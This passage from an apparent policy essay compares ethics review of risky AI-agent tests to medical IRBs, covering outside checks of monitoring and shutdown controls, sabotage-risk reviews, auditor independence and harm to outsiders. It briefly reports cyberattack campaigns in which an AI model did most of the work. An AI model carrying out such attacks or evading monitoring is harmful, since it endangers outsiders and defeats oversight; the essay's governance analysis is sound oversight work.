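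Suppose the panel then approves the test by five votes to two, and both opponents are outsiders. The directors would learn from the opponents' written opinion that two of the three outsiders thought the test too dangerous, and could then stop it.

For a test on the live internet, the company could also require a second review, in which an outside security team checks the monitoring and shutdown controls for itself. That might take two weeks and bring the whole process to about three weeks, compared with a few days under the simple rules. These times are guesses, and a company would quickly learn the real ones.

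A three-week delay could be a serious problem, because the test might be how the company finds out whether the agent is dangerous before customers get it. If review is so slow that the company skips the test and releases the agent anyway, the public is worse off. The company could reduce this risk by delaying the release until the test is finished, and by requiring the second review only for experiments that could harm people outside the company.

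### Where the analogy with medical boards breaks

IRB members can usually see a study's complete file. An AI company has more reason to hide details from outsiders, because a leak could help somebody steal a model or bypass its safeguards. Gomez and colleagues report that when METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR relied mainly on the company's responses to detailed assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence directly. Outside reviewers in this position depend on the company for their facts. Letting them read sensitive files on the company's premises would help, but they would still need to know which files to ask for.

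Independent experts are also harder to find. A hospital that needs another cardiologist can ask a hospital across town, but many of the people who understand the most advanced AI agents work for the company, for its competitors, or for testers who need its cooperation. Gomez and colleagues saw a similar problem with auditors recruited from a company's technical teams, who might check controls they had helped design. A security specialist from a bank knows less about AI but a lot about break-ins, and may be the better choice for a test like the one above.

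Medical trials often follow much the same protocol for years, while researchers may change an agent's instructions several times a day. A panel can't review every change, but it could approve limits on what the agent may access, how long it may run and how much it may spend, and let the researchers vary the rest. Any test outside those limits would need a new review.

Even the limits would quickly become outdated. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. Three months later it disclosed a campaign in which AI did most of the work. According to Gomez and colleagues, even a rapid audit takes six to eight weeks, about half the usual time between major model releases. Audits are therefore better suited to checking how the panel works than to approving individual experiments.

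AI experiments differ from clinical trials most in who could be harmed. A patient can refuse to join a trial, but a stranger whose computer an AI agent attacks has no such choice. The best-documented contribution of lay members on IRBs is to question the consent form, and an experiment that puts strangers at risk in this way has no consent form. A lay member reviewing one would need a different job, such as asking who could be harmed, whether anyone could warn those people, and whether the company would compensate them.

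Medical researchers examine their participants, so they have a good chance of noticing when one gets ill. But if an AI experiment damages an outsider's computer, the owner may never learn the cause. The panel should therefore ask how the company would discover harm to outsiders before asking how likely that harm is.
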